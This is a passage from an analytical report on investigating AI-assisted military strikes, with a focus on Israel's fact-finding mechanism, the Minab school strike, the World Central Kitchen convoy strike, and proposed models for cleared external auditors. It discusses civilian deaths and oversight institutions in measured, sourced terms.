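Most allegations about combat go to the General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism. The military created it in 2014 on the advice of the Turkel Commission, a public inquiry into an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a major general from outside the operational units leads the mechanism, which includes specialists in intelligence, targeting and weapons. Soldiers must cooperate with it, and in return the law makes the findings and the material behind them privileged, so its full reports normally stay secret.

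The findings go to the military advocate general, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Complainants learn the result, within legal and security limits, and the advocate general sometimes publishes the decision. In a criminal investigation, military police have to collect the evidence again, and the public usually hears little until someone is charged.

The advocate general is well protected from commanders, who must follow the office's legal advice. But giving that advice also creates a conflict of interest, because the advocate general heads both the lawyers who advise on strikes and the prosecutors who review them. The IDF points out that the two groups have been in separate units since 2007, but they still have the same boss. This matters most when the question is whether a targeting method that the advisers accepted was lawful.

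The attorney general can review the advocate general's decisions, and anyone affected by a strike, Israeli or not, can petition the Supreme Court. The court publishes its judgments, although the state can ask to show it secret evidence in private. In its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, the court required that an independent investigation follow such an attack and examine how accurately the military had identified the target. An honest investigation would have to cover Lavender if Lavender had supplied the target's name. However, the ruling concerned civilians who take part in fighting. The military may argue that the ruling doesn't extend to members of Hamas's armed wing, whom the military treats as lawful targets because they are members.

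The military censor, an officer in military intelligence, affects what Israelis can read about strikes. Israeli media must submit articles on many security subjects before publication, and the censor can cut or ban them. In 1989 the Supreme Court limited this power to cases where publication would almost certainly do real harm to security. Outlets may not reveal what the censor removed, so a reader of the Lavender investigation can't tell whether the journalists didn't know a missing detail or the censor removed it.

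Two civilian bodies, a public commission and the state comptroller, could examine the software as a system instead of one incident at a time. The government can appoint another public commission, but the political argument over a state commission has mostly been about the failures that allowed the 7 October attack. The comptroller can audit the military, but a parliamentary subcommittee can keep parts of the reports secret. The military also began its own review of the Gaza ground offensive, with findings due by late 2026, according to Ynet's *IDF Investigation*.

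### The numbers

By August 2024 the military had referred more than a thousand incidents to the fact-finding mechanism and opened 74 criminal investigations, according to the IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024). Forty-four of those investigations were about deaths in detention and only six were about illegal use of force.

In +972 Magazine's *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*, a staff member of Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group, gives a more exact figure of at least 1,456 referrals by the end of July 2024. Two years later the mechanism had completed about 150 reviews. At that pace, the rest would take roughly another 25 years, even with no new referrals. Only four incidents are known to have gone from the mechanism to a criminal investigation. The military's courts have convicted two soldiers of offences against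 Palestinians in this war, one for abusing detainees and the other for looting.

The small number of convictions does not prove that the reviews were dishonest, since many civilian deaths in war are not crimes. The delay is harder to defend, because the military's guidelines set an initial limit of 30 days for a review, according to Yesh Din, and a database or a soldier's memory can change a great deal in two years.

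Other counts don't match these. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported as many as 3,000 preliminary reviews and about 100 criminal investigations. It had earlier reported more than 1,000 preliminary reviews, about 350 of which had become more detailed inquiries. Officials may be counting different stages. *The Israeli Army Says It Investigates Itself. Where Do Those Investigations Stand?*, a 2024 Associated Press article, reported that the military refused to give a full list of its investigations. Without that list, outsiders cannot reconcile the totals.

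Action on Armed Violence, a London monitoring group, used public reports to list 52 cases in which the military had said it would investigate harm to Palestinian civilians. According to Osman's *Israel closes 8 in 9 war crime allegations without charges*, the military had closed seven of these cases (about 13 per cent) without finding fault, and another 39 (75 per cent) were still open or had no known result. The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says* was therefore misleading when it reported in August 2025 that Israel had closed 88 per cent of cases without charges or a finding of wrongdoing, because that figure includes the 39 unresolved cases.

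The tally includes only cases prominent enough for the military to publicly promise an investigation. Those cases probably got more attention than the rest of the thousand or more incidents that the military referred for review, so the tally can't be extended to all of them. The unresolved cases in the tally include an air strike that killed 45 people at a tented camp in Rafah in May 2024, according to AURDIP's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse*.

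The Jerusalem Post reported that the military had also closed dozens of cases without announcing it, many of them about deaths in detention, and had delayed publishing the details for fear that the international courts in The Hague would use them against Israel. This is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting informants or sensors, because evidence that could help a court does not necessarily endanger an army in the field. Israel also has a reason to publish, because the International Criminal Court is supposed to leave a case alone if the country concerned is genuinely investigating it. Military lawyers told The Jerusalem Post in August 2026 that tough decisions against soldiers helped to defend Israel at the court.

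Israel was quicker to publish after its 2014 war in Gaza. The advocate general had issued four public updates by June 2015, according to Amnesty International's *Internal investigations, no accountability*. But OCHA's *Gaza two years on* records that, two years after the war, about 360 reported incidents had led to 31 criminal investigations and only one indictment, of three soldiers for looting.

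### The World Central Kitchen strike

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the aid group World Central Kitchen and killed seven people. The military's fact-finding mechanism finished its initial investigation in less than 72 hours. On 5 April the IDF published *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), which called the strike a grave mistake that had seriously violated orders and procedures. The chief of staff dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three of their superiors.

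Australia sent Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, to examine Israel's response to the strike that killed an Australian citizen, Zomi Frankcom. Binskin had no power to compel anyone to cooperate, but he met the head of the mechanism and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, published his findings in *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), which is much more informative than the Israeli statement.

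A local guard on one of the aid trucks had fired into the air, and brigade officers took this to mean that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. Their superiors refused permission to strike at the warehouse, and the division commander ordered no more strikes around aid convoys that night. When the vehicles left, the car carrying the gunmen drove north and the aid workers drove west. A drone operator thought one of the charity's drivers had put a gun into a car. The Press and Journal reported that the military later said it may have been a bag. The brigade then hit the aid workers' three cars in four minutes, as survivors moved from one to the next.

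Binskin identified four points that the investigation had found but the public statement left out:

- The details of the aid workers' planned journey had not reached the brigade.
- The car with the gunmen had gone the other way.
- The charity's markings were invisible to the drone operators at night.
- The breach of procedure was in the second and third strikes, because nobody had identified the people in those cars afresh.

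The military had all this within three days, and officials disclosed it in interviews soon afterwards. Little of it seems to need protection as secret intelligence. Officials did not give Binskin the drone's audio, which might show what the operators and officers said to each other. Australia asked for the audio on behalf of Frankcom's family, and SBS reported that Australia had received no reply. The Israeli ambassador was still avoiding the question in 2026, according to SBS's *Israeli ambassador rejects plea from Zomi Frankcom’s family and refuses to apologise* (2026).

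The advocate general had told Binskin to expect a decision on prosecution a month or two after the report was complete. The decision came in August 2026, more than two years after the strike. In the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), the military found "serious failures" but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The chief military prosecutor made the decision because the new advocate general knew one of the officers involved.

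The military's new account is more favorable to the officers than the one Binskin heard. The military now cites the cars' departure from their agreed route among the reasons for the mistaken belief that they carried Hamas members. But the head of the mechanism had told Binskin that the military discovered the change of route only later, and Binskin found that the brigade had decided to attack before the cars turned south. The military also says that attempts to contact the charity were unsuccessful. In Binskin's version, a liaison office reached the charity's American headquarters, which got a text from a worker in Gaza saying the guards had "fake guns", but the exchange was too slow to stop the attack. The military no longer mentions the division commander's order or the brigade's failure to make a fresh identification.

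World Central Kitchen called the account untrue and asked for an independent investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026). Without Binskin's visit, outsiders would have had little to compare the account with.

Foreign pressure is the most obvious reason this strike was investigated so quickly. The dead included citizens of Britain, Poland, the United States, Canada and Australia, and the charity had good relations with the Israeli military. The mistake was also unusually easy to explain without revealing an informant, because the evidence consisted mostly of one drone's video and the decisions of a few officers. When Israeli troops killed 15 people, including paramedics, near Rafah in March 2025, the military withdrew part of its first account after phone footage contradicted it (Frankel and Magdy, 2026,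 *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). It published interim findings the next month. A family bombed at home because of a name in a database is unlikely to have foreign governments or phone footage to support its case, and explaining the strike would involve the intelligence that the military most wants to protect.

### Has any published finding mentioned AI?

None of the five decisions of August 2026 mentions AI, Lavender or the Gospel. They deal with the aid convoy, two incidents involving the medical charity MSF, the Rafah killings, and the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab, her relatives and two paramedics. The military opened criminal investigations in the last two cases, and the Rajab investigation concerns alleged failures in coordinating the ambulance's journey. The other four decisions were based mainly on what troops or drone operators saw at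 the time. There may therefore have been nothing about AI to report, but the military did not say that it had checked whether AI was involved.

The World Central Kitchen inquiry comes closest to an answer. The head of the mechanism confirmed to Binskin that the brigade had used only the drone operators' video to identify the gunmen as Hamas. If that is right, neither Lavender nor the Gospel supplied the identification. Software could still have marked people or objects on the video, but Binskin does not discuss any such software.

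Another decision concerns a shell that troops fired in February 2024 into a building in Khan Yunis that housed MSF staff, killing two women. The military found that the troops lacked the latest information, which showed that the building was an MSF site. It did not explain which system held that information or why it had not reached the troops, so a reader can't tell whether the same gap could affect a target that the Gospel suggests.

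According to Airwars, Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in an AI-assisted strike. The military says its reviewers collect material including orders, open-source material, interviews with commanders and data on the "means and methods" of an attack. That data could include software logs, but the military doesn't list them.

The mechanism may also be poorly suited to investigating these strikes, because it examines "exceptional incidents", in which something seems to have gone wrong by the military's own standards. If the army did authorise officers to accept Lavender's names after 20 seconds, an officer who did so and killed the wrong person was following the approved method. Reviewers could find that nobody had broken an order and close the file without asking whether the method was reckless.

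## How far can outside investigators get without secret evidence?

Journalists, human rights groups and UN investigators have examined many mistaken strikes without access to the attackers' files. They work from satellite images, videos on social media, photographs of missile fragments, interviews, funeral notices and, occasionally, documents obtained through the courts. At Minab they showed within about ten days that an American missile had probably hit a building that had looked like a school for years, and by July they had named most of the dead. But almost everything they know about why the military attacked the building comes from officials who were not authorised to talk.

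### Reconstructing the Minab strike from public evidence

Human Rights Watch (2026) published an analysis about a week after the strike. Iran had shut down the internet and researchers could not safely speak to witnesses, so they instead checked 14 videos and photographs of the attack's aftermath and four more from funerals. They also compared about 40 public satellite images from the past 25 years and bought newer ones.

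Older satellite images show that the wall between the school and the naval base went up sometime from February to September 2016. In the same months, a street entrance with no guard post appeared, and two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the school disappeared. The Washington Post (2026) dated the wall to 2015, perhaps because it had different images. Satellite images can only place a change between one image and the next, so the date is always a range. On either date, the military had about a decade to correct its target database.

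Satellite images also helped narrow the time of the attack. They showed the school intact at 10:23 that morning, and the first video appeared online at 11:47. Witnesses later narrowed this 84-minute window. Airwars (2026) collected dozens of accounts, including one from a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class when the first missile hit at around 11:16. Iranian officials had earlier given the time as 10:45.

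These accounts help show whether anyone could have called off the second missile. The teacher thought it hit less than a minute after the first, and an 11-year-old survivor remembered a gap of a few seconds. One mother said the school had phoned her at 11:08, before either missile hit. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal phoned parents after the first hit, but the doctor may have been repeating what others had said. A short interval therefore looks more likely, and it would have left nobody time to examine the first hit.

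The damage suggests that the attackers aimed at the building. Human Rights Watch found at least eight points of impact across the compound and thought that ten buildings had probably been direct targets. At five of them, including the school, a munition seemed to have gone through the roof before exploding. A stray missile would be unlikely to cause this pattern. UN investigators later counted seven detonation points, and AP counted at least five damaged buildings. The totals depend on how sharp the images are and on whether two neighbouring craters count as one hit, but none supports the stray-missile theory.

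Human Rights Watch could not say whose missile it was. Israel's military replied that it knew of no Israeli strikes in the area, and the US military did not reply. The best early evidence was a video released by Iran's Mehr News Agency, which shows a Tomahawk diving into the naval base while smoke is already rising near the school. The US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, matched buildings and roads in the video with satellite images to work out where the camera was and what it was filming. It published this on 8 March, a day after President Trump had blamed Iran, as ProPublica noted.

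The video does not show a missile hitting the school itself. The Open Source Munitions Portal, which Airwars runs with Armament Research Services, identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk. But Tomahawks also hit the base next door, and a photograph of a fragment does not prove where it landed. Iranian media reported that the fragments had been collected as evidence, so outside experts would need Iran's permission to examine them. American responsibility is still very likely, because the video, the fragments, the timing and the military's own leaked finding all support that conclusion.

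### Naming the dead

Airwars does not accept a government's list of victims unless independent sources support it, so its researchers looked for each name on the Minab prosecutor's list in family posts, interviews, school tributes and messages from sports clubs. They left two children out of the minimum count because only one source named them. The group now lists at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and at most 168. An older passage on the same page still gives a minimum of 152.

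Variant spellings can make it hard to tell whether two entries name the same person. The list includes an eight-year-old called Amirali Jadavi and, since September, an Amir Ali Jadavi of unknown age, who may be the same boy. Iranian news agencies also circulated portraits of several victims that appear to be AI-generated. Such mistakes could change the total by one or two without changing what investigators can conclude from it about the strike.

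A more serious problem is that most of the evidence comes from a country that controls what people say. AP found that families feared retribution for speaking out, and that people had reportedly been detained for trying to contact foreign media. The government also used state media's higher figure of 168. Its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168", and the national football team arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins. The prosecutor's lower count is more credible because it contradicts the figure the government used.

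AP's reconstruction, published on 1 July, drew on a Minab resident, rights workers, a teachers' union representative and American officials. AP found that some pupils were children of Revolutionary Guard officers and others came from the local Baluch minority. One father collected his son about ten minutes before the explosions. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that staff cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists that people there knew were out of date. Stopping that work is a plausible cause of mistakes in general, but nobody has shown that the updates would have reached this school before February.

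| What outsiders established | How | When | Washington's public position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school had long been separate from the base | Satellite images | 3 to about 7 March | Investigating |
| A Tomahawk hit the compound | Geolocated video | 8 March | Trump had blamed Iran |
| The school was easy to find online | Archived website, photographs and a business listing | 12 March | Investigating |
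| At least 157 people died | Names matched across sources | By 1 July | No death toll |

The military worked out what had happened at least as quickly as the outsiders did. Its initial finding had leaked by 5 March, and one of CNN's sources, quoted by The New Arab, said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Unlike the military, the outsiders published their findings. In May the head of Central Command would say only that the incident "correlated" with an American strike. Airwars's entry, last updated in October, still lists the number of deaths the United States has conceded as "None".

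### Where the public evidence stops

None of this shows how the school got onto the target list. Whether an analyst nominated it by hand or a program revived an old entry and ranked it highly, the missiles would have left the same craters and killed the same children. Sharper satellite images and more interviews in Minab would therefore not help to decide between these explanations.

Outsiders can establish what a competent check would have found. Reuters found dozens of photographs of pupils online, some showing girls in pink and white uniforms. Engineers could also run commercial change-detection software on old satellite images to see whether it detects the new wall. If it did, the military would find it harder to argue that no available tool could have caught the mistake. The test wouldn't show whether anyone ran such a check in Maven, or what the approving officer saw on screen.

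Outsiders faced the same limit in the al-Rawi case. They could name the dead student, but only an official's general remark suggested that AI was involved.

### The files The New York Times sued for

Requests for records can get closer to the reasons for a strike. In 2017 the journalist Azmat Khan began asking for the military's own assessments of civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State. The New York Times had to sue the Defense Department and Central Command to get many of them. It obtained more than 1,000 assessments and published its findings in December 2021. Most of the assessments were short, according to Airwars, but more than a dozen were full command investigations, each dozens of pages long.

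Khan and her colleagues also visited more than 100 strike sites and interviewed survivors, which the military's assessors had hardly ever done. In its files, the military cited mistaken identity in only about 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The reporters did not choose the sites at random, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But visits can reveal misidentifications that the military's assessors miss, because neighbours can say who lived in a house, and an assessor who watches the same video as the crew will tend to make the same identification.

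The files show how such errors looked from inside a headquarters. In Ramadi in November 2015, staff saw a person dragging "an unknown heavy object" and recognised it as a child only when they replayed the footage on a 62-inch television. In Raqqa a year later, the coalition watched a building for six hours and still mistook at least seven civilians for armed men in tactical vests. In May 2017, the coalition attacked a vehicle because of its speed, and officials who reviewed the video afterwards quickly saw that the two people killed were children. Central Command admitted that August to killing two civilians, but the document identifying them as children came out more than three years later.

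According to the Times, none of the released files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. They do give the attackers' reasons, which satellite images cannot show. But they are too early to help much with questions about AI, because they cover strikes only up to January 2018, weeks after the military first used Maven's image recognition in the field. Such files are also slow to obtain. If a request filed in March 2026 for the Minab files took as long as Khan's, the public would not see them until around the end of 2030.

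### 8,198 deaths or 1,437?

By June 2023, the coalition against Islamic State had admitted 1,437 casualties, about 18 per cent of the 8,198 deaths in Airwars's minimum count. Many of the cases the coalition admitted began as referrals from Airwars, so the official count would probably have been lower without outside monitors.

Airwars bases its count on local reports and generally includes an incident if at least two credible sources describe the deaths and the coalition probably carried out a strike nearby. The coalition started its count from its own strike records and accepted a death only if it could match the report to one of its attacks and thought civilian harm was more likely than not.

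Suppose a family of five dies in a house in west Mosul. Neighbours post the names but get the date wrong by a day. The coalition finds no strike on that street on that date and rejects the report, while Airwars counts five deaths. Even if the neighbours had the date right, video of the strike might show only a roof collapsing, because the family was indoors.

Airwars can also be wrong. An Iraqi shell may have killed the family while coalition jets were overhead, or one of the five may have been a fighter whom relatives described as a shopkeeper. In 2017 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, then the coalition's commander, argued in Foreign Policy that reports of civilian casualties were vastly inflated, and criticised Airwars for relying on claims it could not verify. Airwars had no access to the strike logs or the classified video. However, the coalition could have answered many of the disputed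 cases by publishing exact times and coordinates, and for most of the war it did not.

Fieldwork suggests that the military missed far more deaths than Airwars wrongly added. Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Amnesty International and Airwars counted over 1,600 civilian deaths in Raqqa in 2017, while the coalition had admitted 159 by the time they published. The Raqqa count is a less independent check because Airwars took part in it, but Amnesty had researchers on the ground. The true total for the whole campaign is probably much closer to Airwars's figure than to the coalition's, though how close is unknown.

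Neither total separates mistaken strikes from those in which planners expected civilians to die.

### What UN fact-finders can do

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in November 2022 to investigate abuses connected with protests there, according to ReliefWeb, and later extended its work. The mission has three members and a staff of investigators. It can interview people who agree to talk, study images and write to governments, but it cannot compel a government to answer or let it in. Iran has long refused it entry. Shalev (2026) reported in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

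The UN mission's September report drew on interviews with 73 people, satellite images, videos and analysis of munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The interviews also covered Iran's crackdown on protesters, so only some of them can have been about Minab. The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", and the pattern of damage supports this well.

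The mission went further and said that the United States had attacked while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission had no internal records against which to check this claim about what people knew. It inferred this awareness from the failure to update the databases and to confirm that the building was a military target. An attacker who knows that the data is old and does not check it may well be reckless, but the withheld alerts and logs would show whether the officers who approved this target knew the data was old. The mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

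The lack of official records matters even more for another strike the mission examined, on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day. The mission blamed the United States, but Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into the city that day. News reports disagree about whether 22 people died or whether that figure includes the injured. *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Gritten, 2026) gives a total of at least 177 dead in both strikes, which fits 22 deaths better. Leaks from inside the military support the outside evidence about Minab, but the mission and Central Command contradict each other about Lamerd, and the American strike log, which would show whether any weapon was aimed there, is secret.

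Washington can argue that the mission had prejudged the case, because four days after the war began it declared that the American and Israeli attacks were contrary to the UN Charter (Le Poidevin, 2026). But whether a war is legal is a separate question from whether a particular strike was, and the same statement criticised Iran's retaliation. The September report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which is hard to reconcile with a bias in Tehran's favour.

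### What leaks add, and what they risk

Leaks have supplied most of what the public knows about the reasons for the Minab strike, including the outdated entry, the analyst's note from 2019 and the alerts that officers reportedly bypassed. None of these would show up in a satellite image. Outsiders can test leaked claims about the physical world, and The New York Times noted that the inquiry's main finding matched a growing body of public evidence. They have no such way to test the account of the alerts.

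The sources also contradict one another about what the military thought the building was and whether AI was to blame. They may all be honest but have seen different parts of the file, or some may want to protect their own agency. Even three sources who agree may not be independent witnesses, since they may all have attended the same briefing.

Leaks can reveal secret evidence, but they can also send the source to prison and endanger other people. In July 2007 American helicopters in Baghdad killed about a dozen people, including two Reuters staff. Reuters requested the cockpit video under the Freedom of Information Act but did not get it. The public saw it only in 2010, after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave it to WikiLeaks along with hundreds of thousands of documents. A court martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence after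 she had served about seven. Some of the documents named Afghans who had helped the coalition and could have exposed them to reprisals, although at the sentencing hearing a general who had reviewed the damage could not name anyone killed as a result.

A leaked Maven log for the Minab school would let investigators answer questions that they cannot answer by any other outside method. But it would be hard to authenticate, since few people outside the military know what a genuine one looks like, and a single page could mislead if a warning appeared on the next page. A newspaper that received the log would have to judge what was safe to print, probably without being able to ask anyone who both understood the system and was free to discuss it.

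## Would cleared external auditors solve the problem?

Cleared external auditors are reviewers from outside the military chain of command who hold security clearances, see the secret evidence about a strike, and publish as much of what they learn as they safely can. Their main advantage is that they could open a Maven log on the military's own system, which would spare them the difficulty a newspaper would have in telling whether a leaked log was genuine.

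No country is publicly known to have a standing auditor of this kind for AI-assisted strikes. But governments have let outsiders examine phone surveillance, special forces raids, intelligence work and air crashes, and how much the public learned has depended heavily on the rules for each review.

### What a law would have to settle

Giving an outsider a clearance leaves most of the design open. A law would have to answer at least these questions:

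- Who grants the clearance, and who can take it away? In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to leave clearance decisions largely to the executive branch. A defence secretary could therefore keep an auditor out by never finishing the background check.
- Can the auditor compel access, or only ask for it?
- Who edits the public report? If the Pentagon has the last word, it can cut an embarrassment along with a secret.
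- Who can dismiss the auditor, and on what grounds?
- Does access include data from allies, or does the auditor need each ally's consent?
- Who on the staff can read a model's logs, rerun an old version and notice that something is missing?

Auditors' need for technical skill is easy to underrate. A retired general or judge may question witnesses well but not know that a log covers only the last of three models that processed a target. People with this knowledge tend to work for the suppliers or the military.

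### The American board that lost its quorum

The closest American precedent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member agency created in its present form in 2007 to review counterterrorism programmes. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a Biden-era essay, recommended the board as a model for overseeing AI. Agencies must give the board the documents and staff interviews it needs, including classified material, and its reports contain no complaints about access. If it is refused, the board can report the refusal to the head of the agency. It can also ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the executive branch.

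The board used that access well in its January 2014 report on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Officials had defended the programme with secret success stories, but the board examined them and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of its members also thought the programme had no sound legal basis, and Congress ended it the next year. A cleared auditor could similarly test Central Command's statement that there was "no indication that AI was used" in the al-Rawi strike by checking what the command had searched.

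But the board has always been small. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. Of its members, only the chair works full time. By the time of the essay it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups. Critics, including one of its members, also complained that it had not tried to get its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool, declassified. Its mandate covers military as well as civilian counterterrorism, so it might just about cover a strike on Islamic State, but it would not cover the war with Iran.

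In January 2025 the board lost most of its members. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that on 21 January a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to ask for their resignations within two days. When they did not resign, the White House dismissed them. According to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), the board had four members at the time and needs three to conduct oversight business. The dismissals left only Beth Williams, a Republican.

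In May, federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the president had unlawfully fired members of an intelligence oversight board. He reasoned that giving the president unlimited power to remove members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. That summer, the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended his ruling. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

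Even a win in court could not have restored those months of lost work to the board. A president who dislikes an inquiry may only need to stop it until people lose interest, so an auditor the president can fire is badly placed to investigate an embarrassing strike.

Congress could reduce this risk by putting the auditor in its own branch of government. The president cannot dismiss the head of GAO, Congress's auditor, who serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress. GAO already has cleared staff and can sue an agency for records. However, the president can block a suit for records of activities he designates as foreign intelligence, and a target database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency might well qualify.

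### Britain's commissioner and its Afghanistan inquiry

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a current or former senior judge who oversees phone tapping, hacking and other covert powers. Officials must hand over whatever the commissioner requires, and a panel of technical experts advises the office. The prime minister generally cannot remove the commissioner unless both houses of Parliament agree. However, the prime minister publishes the commissioner's annual report and may leave out passages that would harm national security.

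Those reports openly describe mistakes, including cases in which someone copied an internet address wrongly and the police went to the home of innocent people. This is about the closest police equivalent to bombing a building because of a bad database entry. The commissioner must also inform the victim of a serious error if that is in the public interest, but nobody has such a duty to the families in Minab.

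An overseer with strong powers can still miss a problem. In 2019 the commissioner said the security service MI5 had handled some intercepted data in an "undoubtedly unlawful" way. Senior MI5 staff had known about the risks for at least a year before they reported them, and the inspectors had not discovered them themselves. The public learned the details through a lawsuit by Liberty, a campaign group.

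An inquiry into British special forces in Afghanistan is a closer example than the commissioner, who does not review air strikes. The defence secretary announced the inquiry in 2022, led by a senior judge, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine alleged unlawful killings on raids between 2010 and 2013. Witnesses can be compelled to testify or face prosecution. The inquiry hears much of the evidence in private, then publishes edited documents and summaries. Those released in January 2025 included an officer's account of hearing that soldiers had killed every man of fighting age on some raids, whether or not he was armed.

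So an outsider can publish very damaging material about a secret unit while protecting names and methods. But the inquiry started about a decade after the last raid. Special forces staff had reportedly deleted data from a server before military police could copy it, and a power to compel documents can't recover deleted files. The minister who sets up such an inquiry can also legally restrict what it publishes, or end it after consulting the chair.

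### The Dutch intelligence committee

The Dutch intelligence review committee, the CTIVD, probably has the best access of any of these bodies. Its staff can search the intelligence services' systems directly, so they can find a document without knowing its name. They can generally see reports from foreign services too, because the Dutch services do not treat the committee as an outside party under originator control.

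The Dutch parliament has a large part in choosing the committee's members. They write a public report and put the secrets in a closed annex, though ministers have the final say on what is a state secret. In 2016 the committee published a review of what Dutch military intelligence contributed to targeting. In 2022 its complaints division issued a binding order for the intelligence services to destroy large sets of data they had kept too long.

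The committee would still have had trouble investigating the Hawija strike because the Americans held most of the evidence. It can read an American report only if the United States sent it to the Netherlands. In 2018, the committee and four other European oversight bodies pointed out that the intelligence services they oversee exchange data with each other, but the oversight bodies cannot discuss the secret details among themselves. If a strike draws on intelligence from five countries, each country's auditor could see one part of the explanation and have no legal way to combine it with the others.

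### Research contracts and crash boards

The Pentagon has also shown secret strike data to outside researchers. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, analysed a year of classified data from Afghanistan while working at CNA, a research organisation that does studies for the military. He found that drone strikes were ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. An unclassified summary made this finding public in 2013, when American officials were praising drones for their precision.

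The same kind of study could compare AI-assisted strikes with others if someone had recorded which strikes used AI. RAND, another research organisation, produced a broader study because Congress required one by law. Its January 2022 report concluded that the Pentagon lacked the organisation, training and equipment to meet its own responsibilities on civilian harm.

RAND and CNA cannot force the Pentagon to hand over files. The Pentagon pays for their work and checks the text for secrets before publication. Researchers who hope for another contract have some reason to soften their criticism. Their studies also explain patterns across strikes, which helps legislators but is not much use to a family that wants to know about one strike.

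Military aviation has a different arrangement, with one investigation for learning lessons and another for publication. After a serious crash, the US Air Force convenes a safety board that can promise witnesses confidentiality. The Air Force may not use their confidential statements to punish anyone, and the board's analysis stays inside the military. A separate accident board receives the factual evidence, interviews witnesses again and publishes a report with an opinion on the cause. By law, that opinion cannot be used as evidence in civil lawsuits. In 1984 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Air Force could refuse freedom-of-information requests for the confidential statements.

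Families like those in *Reynolds* would now normally receive an account of the errors made by the mechanics and crew. This is a large improvement, even though officers run both boards. An external auditor could similarly publish a timeline based on logs and keep candid interviews private. The existing boards would not have investigated Minab, because a missile hitting the location its planners chose is not an air accident.

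| Model | Can it compel access? | Who can end its work? | Who controls what it publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board | Yes, with help from agency heads and the attorney general | The president did in 2025 | Agencies decide what to declassify |
| UK commissioner | Yes | Mainly Parliament | The prime minister can cut passages |
| UK Afghanistan inquiry | Yes | The minister, after consulting the chair | The chair and the minister |
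| Dutch committee | Yes, by direct search | The government, on limited legal grounds | Ministers decide what is secret |
| RAND and CNA studies | No | The sponsor | The Pentagon checks for secrets |
| US Air Force crash boards | Yes, within the military | Commanders | The Air Force |

In every row the government keeps some control over publication. That seems unavoidable, since no state is likely to let an outsider decide alone which of its secrets to publish. But the law could make this control easier to see by requiring officials to give a legal ground for each cut and letting the auditor publish that ground and the length of the missing passage.

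### What Deeks would do

Ashley Deeks, who described the double black box, proposes several forms of oversight rather than a single auditor. In Just Security, Deeks calls for a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute. If Congress cannot agree on one, it should at least require reports on how agencies use AI. Congress could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff, and the executive could have several agencies jointly review risky tools before using them.

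In a March 2026 lecture, Deeks suggested that a law could require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI. Deeks doubted that international agreements would achieve much, because they are hard to enforce, and expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced larger ones (summarised in Handrinos (2026), *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*). Deeks also counts on foreign allies and technology companies, which sometimes know about secret tools and have some leverage over the government.

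Most of these measures would apply before or during a system's use. A presidential signature on Maven would show who was responsible for adopting it, but not what the system displayed about a building in Minab. The permanent committee staff might help more after a mistake, because a committee with its own engineers could ask for the alert log and the model version, whereas senators have so far mostly asked for "the findings".

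### The bills in Congress

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills on military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that certain AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained people. Maven would have failed that test early on, when it correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish what a person did from what the machine did, which investigators need to know for almost any AI-assisted strike.

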